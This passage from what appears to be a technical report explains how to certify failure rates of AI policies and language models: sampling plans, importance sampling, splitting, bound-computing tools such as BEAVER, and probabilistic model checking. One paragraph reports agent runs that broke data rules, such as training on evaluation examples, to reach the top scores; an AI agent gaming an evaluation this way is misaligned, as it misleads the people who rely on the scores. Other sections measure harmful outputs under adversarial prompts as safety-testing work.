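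AISI's charts of these steps show the range from the worst run to the best. This range tends to widen as a tester adds runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. The number of runs differs between models, and for some it falls from 10 or 15 to 5 at the largest computing budgets. A model with five runs may therefore look more consistent than one with ten only because it had fewer chances to do unusually well or badly.

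Small samples are most dangerous when the tester wants to show that a model cannot do something. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success probability could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

### Errors that void the test

All these calculations assume that the tester follows the plan, and stopping when the results look good breaks it. If a tester accepts a policy as soon as it produces 59 clean runs in a row, however many runs came before, a policy that fails 5% of the time will eventually pass, after about 390 runs on average. Unlike the 59-run plan, Wald's test lets the tester check the results after every run, because its limits account for the repeated checks.

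The same weakness lets a bad policy through if its developer keeps submitting it with trivial changes, as in the earlier example of ten versions tried on 50 seeds. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes the statistician Ed Schilling's view that a coordinated scheme of sampling plans is more effective than a single plan. A certifier should at least record every submission and count earlier failures against later submissions. The section on certificates discusses when a changed policy deserves a new test.

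Repeating one task many times cannot replace trying many tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. A tester who runs 10 random tasks 30 times each has a 60% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. If the tester treated these as 300 independent runs, they would claim a failure probability below 1%. The standard calculations require independence, as BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states for its own plans.

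The loss of information depends on how much the tasks differ. If the tester makes m runs on each task, the effective number of independent runs is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. For the agent that succeeded on 34.4% of attempts, the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply that ρ is about 0.6. Its 5,000 runs, ten on each of 500 tasks, would then give about as precise an estimate of its success rate on new tasks as single runs on 800 different tasks. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it allows for this by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs to calculate the error bands.

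An unreliable verdict rule can also distort the test. If a policy fails 5% of the time but the rule detects only 60% of failures, the tester sees a failure rate of 3%. The policy then passes the 59-run plan 17% of the time instead of 5%. To bring that back down to 5%, the tester needs 99 runs, and must know what share of failures the rule misses. If the rule instead wrongly fails 1% of good runs, even a perfect policy has a 45% chance of failing the 59-run plan and a 95% chance of failing the 299-run plan. Testers should therefore check the rule on runs whose correct verdicts they know, especially before using a plan that allows no failures.

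Sometimes the results depend more on the verdict rule than on the policy. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. Their best agent completed 3.8% of the tasks when every checkpoint had to pass, but scored 43.9% with partial credit. Conde, Mendes and colleagues point out that a list of known security holes is often incomplete, so when an agent finds a new one, it may be counted as a false alarm. They recommend updating the list and rescoring the old runs.

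An acceptance rule based only on quality may reward cheating. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation. Those runs included the seven highest scores, so a customer who chose the best-scoring program would have bought one that broke the rules. Excluding all ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the differences between pairings.

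The tester must also fix the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose the plan requires 8 successes in 10 runs, the policy achieves 7, and the tester decides that 7 is close enough. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time then has a 65% chance of passing instead of 38%. If the tester would also have accepted 6, the chance is higher still, and nobody can calculate the test's error risk when the threshold depends on the results.

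Excluding inconvenient runs has a similar effect. A tester who drops crashed runs as technical problems may remove the failures that matter most, so the plan should state how to count crashes and timeouts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted programs that could not be scored as failed attempts, and they labeled each comparison as planned or added later. Before drawing the first seed, a certifier can also give the developer a dated copy of the plan with the number of runs, the threshold and the verdict rule.

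## Bounding failures too rare to observe

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails no more than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. At one minute per run, that would take almost six years on one machine, or three weeks on 100. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs, and any change to the policy means starting the count again. A good policy can also fail the test, since one that fails on average once in ten million runs still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million.

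Rates this low matter when many people use a system. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give about one a day if it is asked a million questions a day.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability. Cheap computing now makes millions of simulated runs practical for some systems, but showing a failure rate below one in a billion still takes about three billion runs without a failure. A simulation may also leave out the conditions that cause the rare failure.

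Redundancy offers a way around the limit if the safeguards are known to fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 runs will both fail once in a million, and testing each takes only about 3,000 runs. But if one kind of input, arriving once in 10,000 runs, defeats both safeguards, they fail together at least 100 times as often. Testing them separately cannot rule this out, and testing them together to show that both fail no more than once in a million runs still takes three million runs.

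The limit applies to tests that record only whether each run passed. A tester of a randomized policy may also know the probabilities behind the draws, or see how close a run came to failing. For example, a tester can calculate that the guard's software has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten A's in a row without running it. With this information, a tester can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare failure from a few thousand runs, or calculate bounds on it without sampling.

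### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling replaces the policy with an altered one that fails often, then corrects for the change. If a run is ten times as likely under the altered policy as under the real one, it counts for one-tenth. For k runs x₁ to xₖ of the altered policy, the estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, P is the probability of the run under the real policy, and Q is its probability under the altered policy. The ratio P/Q is the likelihood ratio.

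Suppose the guard's software draws a 20-night schedule, choosing A with probability 0.5 each night, and crashes if every night is A. The true probability of a crash is 0.5²⁰, or about 0.95 in a million. The tester raises the probability of A to 0.9. Now 0.9²⁰ of schedules crash, or about 12%, and each crash is given a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million, to correct for the changed odds. If 122 of 1,000 altered schedules crash, the estimate is 0.122 × 7.8, or about 0.95 in a million, with a typical error of about 8.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 145 million schedules to be as accurate.

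Suppose the software also crashes when every night is B, but the tester doesn't know this. The true failure probability is then twice as high. The altered policy draws 20 B's with a probability of only 0.1²⁰, so the tester will almost certainly never see this crash. The estimate stays near 0.95 in a million, half the true value, and the calculated error still looks small. The method is still technically unbiased, because a schedule of 20 B's would have a weight of about 95 trillion if it ever appeared.

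If the altered policy can never produce the second crash, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many runs the tester does. Angell and colleagues therefore require the altered policy to be able to produce everything the real policy can. This is necessary but, as the 20 B's show, not enough for a reliable estimate. A tester who suspects both crashes can draw half the schedules with A at 90% and half with A at 10%, and calculate Q for the mixture, but this protects only against routes to failure that the tester thought of.

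For language models, Angell and colleagues build the altered policy by changing the model's internal activations as it writes. They add a multiple of the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples, which makes harmful answers more likely. The method can also mix in the original model's probabilities at each step, so that every answer the original model could give remains possible. Alternatively, it can return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the test requests.

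They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests at temperature zero. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from the 10,000. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

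However, the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for much rarer failures. For one request, the method estimated a probability of about five in a trillion, which is too small to check by sampling.

The wording of a request can also matter more than the precision of the estimate. One request to the model Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of it that were not designed to defeat the safeguards, and the worst paraphrase had a 19% chance. A certificate for the original wording would therefore give a customer almost no assurance about the other ways people might phrase the request.

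### Restarting from near misses

Multilevel splitting restarts the runs that came closest to failing, without changing the policy's probabilities. The tester needs a score for how close a run is to failure and a way to save a run's state and continue from it with new random draws.

For the crash after 20 A's, the score can be the number of A's at the start of the schedule. The tester begins 3,200 schedules and keeps those that open with five A's, which should be about 100. Continuing each of these 32 times gives another 3,200 attempts, of which about 100 should reach ten A's. Two more rounds extend the schedules to 15 and then 20 A's. If exactly 100 succeed in each round, the estimate is (100/3,200)⁴, or one in 1,048,576, which is the true value. The four rounds take 12,800 runs of five nights each, and the typical error is about 20%.

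Splitting would also miss the crash after 20 B's. A schedule that opens with B scores zero, so the tester discards it in the first round and again reports half the true risk. Splitting doesn't help with failures that arrive without warning, either. If a fault occurs on one particular draw, no earlier state is closer to failure than any other.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closely related to splitting to estimate the probability that a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The program generates 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest responses. It then makes small changes to these prompts, accepting a changed prompt only if its response is at least as long as the shortest response from the original 100. Once it has a new set of 1,000, it repeats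 the process.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. Each of the three cutoffs contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 calls to the model. The same number of ordinary samples would contain about one such response on average.

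In four test cases, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and they warn that ties, such as many responses of the same length, can bias the result. The method also assumes that the prompt determines the length of the response. That holds for the open models they ran at temperature zero, but they tested Claude with its provider's default random sampling, so a prompt could have been kept because of a single chance response.

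Another limitation is that the prompts are artificial. The program builds each one from 40 tokens using a small language model's internal word map, and switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. We can therefore use the results to compare models on the same prompts, but not to estimate how often real users will see the problem.

### Adding up the possible outputs

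A tester who can read a language model's token probabilities can add up the probabilities of possible outputs instead of sampling outputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time. The possible outputs form a tree that starts from the prompt and branches at each token. The probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it.

BEAVER, their program, repeatedly picks the most probable branch that it has not yet resolved. If the output is unfinished, the program runs the model once (a forward pass) to get the next tokens and their probabilities. If the output is finished, the verdict rule labels it pass or fail. At any moment, the probability that the model obeys the rule lies between these bounds:

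- **Lower bound:** the total probability of finished outputs that pass.
- **Upper bound:** 1 minus the total probability of finished outputs that fail.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid, and the model must not promise one. This table follows the calculation:

| Branch | Probability | What happens | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | Splits into "No" (0.80), "Yes" (0.15) and "Perhaps" (0.05) | 0 to 1 |
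| "No" | 0.80 | Ends there (0.72) or continues with "but" (0.08) | 0 to 1 |
| "No", finished | 0.72 | Pass | 0.72 to 1 |
| "Yes" | 0.15 | Ends there (0.12) or continues with "if" (0.03) | 0.72 to 1 |
| "Yes", finished | 0.12 | Fail | 0.72 to 0.88 |

After three forward passes, the branches "No, but", "Perhaps" and "Yes, if" are still unresolved. Their total probability, 0.16, is the gap between the bounds. Whatever these branches contain, the model has already failed if the company requires it to obey the rule at least 90% of the time, and has already passed if the company requires 70%. If the company requires 80%, the tester has to continue with the next branch, "No, but".

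These bounds need no confidence level, because the program calculates them from the model's own probabilities. The tester can stop at any time and still have correct bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of expansion needs fewer forward passes to resolve every branch whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. Any method must expand all the unfinished branches above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

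The tolerance limits each unresolved branch separately, so many small branches can together exceed it. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes computer commands and the tolerance is 0.08. The program stops with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, leaving a third of the probability unresolved. Rejecting forbidden commands as soon as they appear would save three of the eight forward passes and lower the upper bound to 0.83. This shortcut is valid only if nothing written later could turn the failure into a pass.

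### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. The prompts included instructions designed to elicit violations. A prompt counted as risky if the model committed the violation more than 10% of the time. For comparison, they built a sampling verifier that draws complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones until the total is enough to decide whether the prompt is risky.

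On toxic text, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampling verifier did, and the sampling verifier used 4.4 times as many forward passes. On insecure code, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 1.2 times as often. The two verifiers' results were nearly the same on email addresses, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few likely addresses.

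The factor of 7.6 exaggerates the advantage over ordinary testing, because the sampling verifier also had to reach a verdict without any statistical error. On toxic text, one of the models, Gemma-3-12B, broke the rule at least 68% of the time on average. At that rate, ten sampled answers will almost always include four or more violations, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 10%. Since the answers had at most 32 tokens, sampling ten of them would take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged 595 on these prompts.

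BEAVER has a clearer advantage when a customer wants certainty about one prompt, or when a tester wants to tell risky prompts from unlucky samples. It bounds the failure probability for each prompt separately, so an average can't hide the risky ones. A tester can then sample prompts and put a Clopper-Pearson interval on the share that are risky. For every model they tested, Wadhwa and colleagues found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts about email addresses were risky.

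### Conditions for a useful bound

BEAVER works only if the tester can read the model's token probabilities, which outside testers of most commercial models cannot do. It also requires a verdict rule that always gives the same answer for the same output. The published bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, so a system that runs at another temperature needs its own calculation. BEAVER saves time by ignoring very unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain correct.

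Token probabilities can vary slightly between runs on the same server, for the reasons given in the section on seeds. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test with a larger budget, the verdict changed for up to two of the 300 prompts per category, partly because of this variation. A certifier should therefore record the probabilities along with the bounds.

Length is the hardest condition to meet. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Even so, the average gap on insecure code stayed wide for Qwen3-4B, a small model:

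| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

To certify a failure probability below one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. Here, each fivefold increase in work removes less than half of what remains, so no practical amount of work would be enough. The method suits narrow tasks much better. If a system can answer only with one of ten short codes, a few forward passes resolve the whole tree and give the exact failure probability for that prompt, even when that probability is one in a billion.

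The full calculation is not feasible for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed it. Each bound is certain for its sampled reasoning, but a claim about the model as a whole is again statistical.

### Proving that a model can fail

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful outputs only. Their program favors branches that are probable and on which the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. When it finds a harmful output, it adds that output's probability to a running total. Because the program counts only harmful outputs it has found, the total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search is badly guided.

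The total is a lower bound on the failure probability, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. If the search finds no harmful outputs, the bound is zero, but there may still be some on branches that the program didn't explore.

In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues gave their search and ordinary sampling a budget of about 1,000 tokens each. Sampling produced no harmful output. The search usually found some and proved lower bounds on its probability of up to about one in a million. For one prompt, the lower bound was about four in ten million, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit from sampling was about 5%. The true probability could be anywhere between the two, a range of five orders of magnitude.

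Some of the bounds were as low as 10⁻³⁴, which proves that a harmful output is possible but has no practical meaning for a customer. Three of the experiments also judged outputs by a list of forbidden words, so an inaccurate or harmless answer containing one of them counted as harmful.

The search can find routes to failure that a tester would be unlikely to guess. In one case, a meaningless fragment of text was among the model's ten most probable tokens, and harmful content followed whenever the model sampled it. Other harmful answers began with a warning or disclaimer and then gave the information. A model altered for importance sampling might rarely produce such answers if the changes mainly make it comply at once.

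Their results also show why a certificate has to include the sampling settings. For one prompt, the lower bound rose from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2 to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1. These are bounds, so the true probabilities may differ by less.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the search by Nazeri and colleagues and compared it with BEAVER on two models and two tasks, using 50 prompts for each pairing of model and task. BEAVER certified 92 of the 200 cases as risky and 43 as safe. The search certified 51 as risky and, as expected, none as safe. The comparison used the 10% threshold, which favors BEAVER because the search was designed to find harm too rare for sampling to detect.

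### Extrapolating from samples

Another approach is to measure risks common enough to estimate and extend the trend to rarer ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often an input drawn from a given distribution would lead to a particular output. The models studied choose their output deterministically, so all the randomness came from the input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the worst risk among prompts that a model would meet after release.

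Suppose a tester estimates the probability of harm for each of several thousand prompts and finds that one prompt in 10 has a risk above one in a million, one in 100 has a risk above one in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. If this pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a risk above 10%. A system that receives a million prompts then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one whose risk is above 10%.

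The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trick that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the trick, and the other prompts' risks wouldn't reveal it. About ten in a million prompts would then fail every time, although the forecast was that one would have a risk above 10%. Nazeri and colleagues rightly object that neither Wu and Hilton nor Jones and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of their estimates.

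Jones and colleagues also had to simplify the risk of each prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the model's probability of writing one fixed harmful answer, which leaves out harmful answers worded differently. Angell and colleagues replaced this probability with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

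That test was fairly easy, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and a random split probably put versions of the same request in both. A forecast for millions of prompts from new users relies much more on the assumed pattern. A tester can use such a forecast to decide which prompts to search more closely, but a certifier should not accept it as an upper bound on the failure probability.

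## Computing failure probabilities by model checking

A tester who has a precise model of a policy's surroundings can use probabilistic model checking to calculate the policy's failure probability instead of estimating it from runs. The method involves no sampling, so the answer needs no confidence level, and a failure probability of one in a billion takes little more work to compute than one of 10%. However, the answer holds only for the surroundings as modeled.

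Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain the procedure with a children's board game. The players throw a die each round and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. A person writes down the rules, and software starts from the opening position and adds every position that can follow, until no new ones appear. A model checker then solves equations to find the probability that the players win. The paper presents Storm, an open-source model checker that can read models written in the language of PRISM, another open-source model checker.

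Volk and colleagues leave out the number of players and the contents of the fruit basket, because neither affects who wins. Such omissions keep a model small enough to solve. The model has 90 states for a version of the game with four pieces of fruit and about 22,500 for the full game with 16.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process gives the effect of each action but leaves the choice of action open. Inserting a policy's action probabilities turns it into a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to each other state:

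Pr(s → s′) = Σ π(a | s) T(s, a, s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum covers all the actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives an example with four positions. At position A, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If another action could also lead from A to B, the formula would add the product of the same two probabilities for that action.

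Suppose a delivery robot is always in one of three states: clear of obstacles, close to one, or in a collision. A clear robot has a 10% chance of coming close to an obstacle at each step. A robot that is close brakes with probability 0.9 or swerves with probability 0.1. Braking always returns it to the clear state, while swerving causes a collision half the time. The resulting chain is:

| From | To clear | To close | To collision |
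|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Close | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of 0.05 is the chance of a swerve multiplied by the chance that a swerve ends in a collision.

### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Model checkers usually take requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A PCTL formula describes something that may happen during a run and sets a limit on its probability:

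| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P≤0.01(F collision) | The robot ever collides with probability at most 1%. |
| P≤0.01(F≤100 collision) | The robot collides within 100 steps with probability at most 1%. |
| P≥0.95(¬collision U delivered) | With probability at least 95%, the robot delivers its package without colliding first. |
| P≤0(¬backup U delete) | The agent never deletes a file before backing it up. |

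F means "eventually", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". The last formula is the backup rule from the earlier table of requirements. It requires that the probability of a deletion with no earlier backup be zero.

### Solving a small example

Let f(s, k) be the probability of reaching a failure within k steps from state s. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recursion:

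- f(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure.
- f(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a failure.
- Otherwise, f(s, k) = Σ Pr(s → s′) f(s′, k − 1), summed over all the next states s′.

For the robot, the probability of a collision within one step is 0 from the clear state and 0.05 from the close state. Within two steps it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 from the clear state. Continuing in this way gives:

| Steps | Collision probability from clear | From close |
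|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.95% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 36% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% |

With no limit on the number of steps, the recursion becomes a pair of equations. If c and d are the probabilities of ever colliding from the clear and close states, then c = 0.9c + 0.1d and d = 0.95c + 0.05. The only solution is c = d = 1, because a robot that drives forever and keeps taking small risks will eventually collide.

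It is more useful to know the probability that the robot collides before it finishes its delivery. Suppose a clear robot has a 10% chance of completing the delivery at each step, and so stays clear without delivering with probability 0.8. The first equation becomes c = 0.8c + 0.1d. Solving the equations gives c = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The robot therefore delivers safely 95.2% of the time, which meets the 95% requirement in the table.

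If the robot swerved one time in a million instead of one in ten, the same two equations would give a collision on about one delivery in two million. A tester who relied on test runs alone would need about six million deliveries without a collision to support that figure with 95% confidence.

Shields that allow some risk need the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve after a given action. To find it, the model checker uses the same recursion but takes the smallest value among the available actions at each step, instead of averaging their values weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the close state, this gives braking a risk of zero and swerving a risk of 50%.

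### Checking the policy that will run

Gross and Spieker apply this procedure to neural networks that learned simple games by trial and error. Their program starts in the first state of the game, gets the network's action probabilities and adds every state that an action with nonzero probability could lead to. It repeats this for each new state, then passes the finished chain to Storm. The program uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any number of layers and neurons.

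They compared the randomized policies with an older method that checks a deterministic version, which always takes the likeliest action:

| Game and event | Likeliest action only | Randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road safely | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 seconds) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 seconds) |
| Freeway: it goes back to its starting position | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 seconds) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 seconds) |
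| Crazy Climber: a falling object ever hits the climber | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 seconds) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 seconds) |
| Avoidance: the agent hits a moving obstacle within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 seconds) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 seconds) |

In Crazy Climber, the deterministic version never collides and the randomized policy always does. A certifier who approved the randomized policy after checking only the deterministic version would have approved a policy that always collides. The delivery robot has the same problem. Its most likely action near an obstacle is to brake, so the deterministic version never collides, but the randomized policy is certain to collide eventually. In Freeway and Avoidance the two versions gave the same results, but a certifier could learn this only by checking both.

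The result of 1.0 does not show how dangerous the Crazy Climber policy is in a normal game, because the requirement had no step limit. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of colliding at each step would also score 1.0. A certificate should use a step limit that matches how long the policy runs in real use.

Checking the randomized policy in Avoidance took 1,325 seconds, almost 900 times as long as checking the deterministic version. Gross and Spieker attribute such slowdowns to the larger number of states and transitions. However, Storm took only 2 seconds to build and check the whole Avoidance environment without a policy, which has the same 15,625 states. Most of the 1,325 seconds was therefore probably spent querying the network and assembling the chain, and better software might speed up those steps.

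All the randomized policies also reached every state in the environment, so building only the reachable part did not make the model smaller. This problem is common because the usual way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities gives every action a probability above zero. A developer could set very small probabilities to zero to make the chain smaller and remove some rare failures. The deployed system would then need the same cutoff, or the certificate would again describe a different policy.

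### Continuous states

The games have a finite number of states, but a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Bacci and Parker handle this by dividing the states into regions. For each region, an optimization program calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network gives each action anywhere in the region. If the bounds for any action are too far apart, the method splits the region and recalculates the bounds for each part.

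The result is an interval model, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker uses the worst value in each range, which gives an upper bound on the true failure probability. Suppose the delivery robot's probability of swerving varies from 6% to 14% with its exact distance from the obstacle. Its probability of colliding from the close state is then between 3% and 7%. Using 7% throughout gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the probability of a collision within four steps, compared with 1.4% in the original example.

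Bacci and Parker tested three tasks. A paddle had to keep a ball bouncing, a car had to avoid overrunning the one ahead, and a controller had to keep a pole near upright. They varied the shape of the regions and how finely the method split them, and sometimes merged regions that lay inside earlier ones:

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starting states | 20 | 0 | 1–2 |
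| Ball, wide range of starting states | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30–111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29–176 |
| Pole | 6 | 0.057 | 69–71 |

For the ball with a wide range of starting states, rectangular regions with merging gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure. The analysis took three minutes longer with octagonal regions and proved that the same policy never failed within 20 steps, so the 63% came entirely from the coarse rectangular regions. A high bound may therefore only mean that the tester should use finer regions, though a low bound does prove that a policy is safe under the model.

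The step counts are small because they were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. A tester cannot get a bound for a whole car journey by repeating the seven-step result, because that result covers only cars that start within a certain range of distances and speeds, and the car may have left that range after seven steps.

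### Requirements on a whole population

Some requirements concern where a group of robots is at each moment, rather than what happens to one robot during a run. Suppose a large fleet waits at one end of a narrow passage that takes one step to cross. At most 10% of the fleet may be in the passage at any time, and at least 90% must eventually get across.

Randomness lets identical robots take turns in the passage without communicating. If they all follow the same fixed policy and enter at once, the whole fleet is in the passage together. If each waiting robot instead enters with probability 0.1 at each step, 10% of the fleet is in the passage after the first step, 9% after the second, and so on, and 90% have crossed after 23 steps.

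Following one robot at a time can hide the difference between these policies, because under both, every robot crosses with probability 1 and spends exactly one step in the passage. In *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties*, Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) study requirements of this kind, with the same limits of 10% and 90%. A formula can limit the share of robots in the passage at a single step, but they explain that even PCTL*, a more expressive version of PCTL, cannot express a limit that holds at every step until enough of the fleet has reached its target.

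One method treats the policy as a rule that turns one distribution of robots into the next. To prove that the fleet meets the requirement, a program searches for a set I of distributions that the fleet never leaves before reaching the target, and a score R that falls at every step. This pair is a certificate in the sense of a mathematical proof that someone else can check, not a complete certificate for a product.

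For the fleet in the passage, let w be the share of robots still waiting and p the share in the passage. One step later, these shares are 0.9w and 0.1w. A suitable choice for I is every distribution with p ≤ 0.1, and a suitable score is R = 200w + 100p. A certifier can then check five conditions:

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| The starting distribution is in I. | At the start, p = 0. |
| Until the fleet reaches the target, each step from I leads back to I. | The new p is 0.1w, which is at most 0.1. |
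| Every distribution in I is safe. | I has the same limit as the requirement. |
| R is never negative in I. | Neither share can be negative. |
| Until the fleet reaches the target, R falls by at least 1 at each step. | R falls by 10w + 100p, which is more than 1 while w + p is above 0.1. |

The first three conditions keep the fleet within the safety limit. The score starts at 200, falls by 1 each step until the fleet reaches the target, and cannot become negative, so the fleet must reach the target within 200 steps. The certifier can confirm this by hand, without trusting the program that found I and R.

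The proof treats each share as exact, but the shares in a real fleet vary by chance. In a fleet of 20 robots, more than two would enter on the first step about 32% of the time. Lowering the entry probability to 0.05 would reduce this to about 8%. A designer who needs a limit on the actual number of robots should therefore leave a margin.

No known method can decide every requirement of this kind. Akshay and colleagues show that the general question is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a question about sequences of numbers that no known algorithm can solve. Their program therefore searches only for certificates of a simple linear form, so a policy may be correct even if the program finds none. It succeeded on all seven verification tasks they tried. The largest had 88 states and took about 70 seconds. The number of robots doesn't affect the size of the calculation.

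Requirements that compare situations need a different calculation, because an ordinary PCTL formula compares one probability with a fixed number. For the guard whose choice of door revealed whether the safe was full, the tester computes the probability of standing at A twice, once starting with the safe full and once with it empty. The results, 70% and 30%, differ by 40 percentage points, and the requirement allows a difference of only one.

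### Language models as policies

Researchers have begun to apply the same procedure to language models. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each game state to a language model in words, read an action from its reply and add the states that could follow. Storm then computes the probability of failure.

Five small open models were tested on Frozen Lake, a slippery four-by-four grid where the player must reach a goal without falling through a hole. Four of them fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the game. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain contained only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. To detect this kind of failure, the tester needs an "until" formula that requires the player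 to reach the goal safely.

These results apply only to deterministic versions of the models. Gross and colleagues fixed the seeds so that each prompt always gave the same reply, because the software that ran the models did not provide token probabilities. Crazy Climber shows why such a result may not hold once the model samples its replies. A tester who can read the token probabilities could calculate each action's probability and insert it into the chain. Otherwise, the tester could sample many replies in each state and build an interval model, but the result would again come with a confidence level.

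Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb also applied model checking to generated text in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They built chains in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token. To limit the size of each chain, their program keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and sends the remaining probability to an end state.

In one test, Gross and colleagues gave several models the words "The player won because" and calculated the probability that male terms would outnumber female ones at some point in the next five tokens. For Mistral-7B, it was 3.65%. The chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. Such results are exact only for the shortened process, though Gross and colleagues call them exact without that qualification. At each step, the program stopped adding tokens once it had covered 80% of the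 probability, or after 15 tokens. Over five steps, the text it kept could account for as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total, so the true probability could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 70%, or higher if the 15-token limit applied. BEAVER avoids this problem by adding the unexplored probability to its upper bound.

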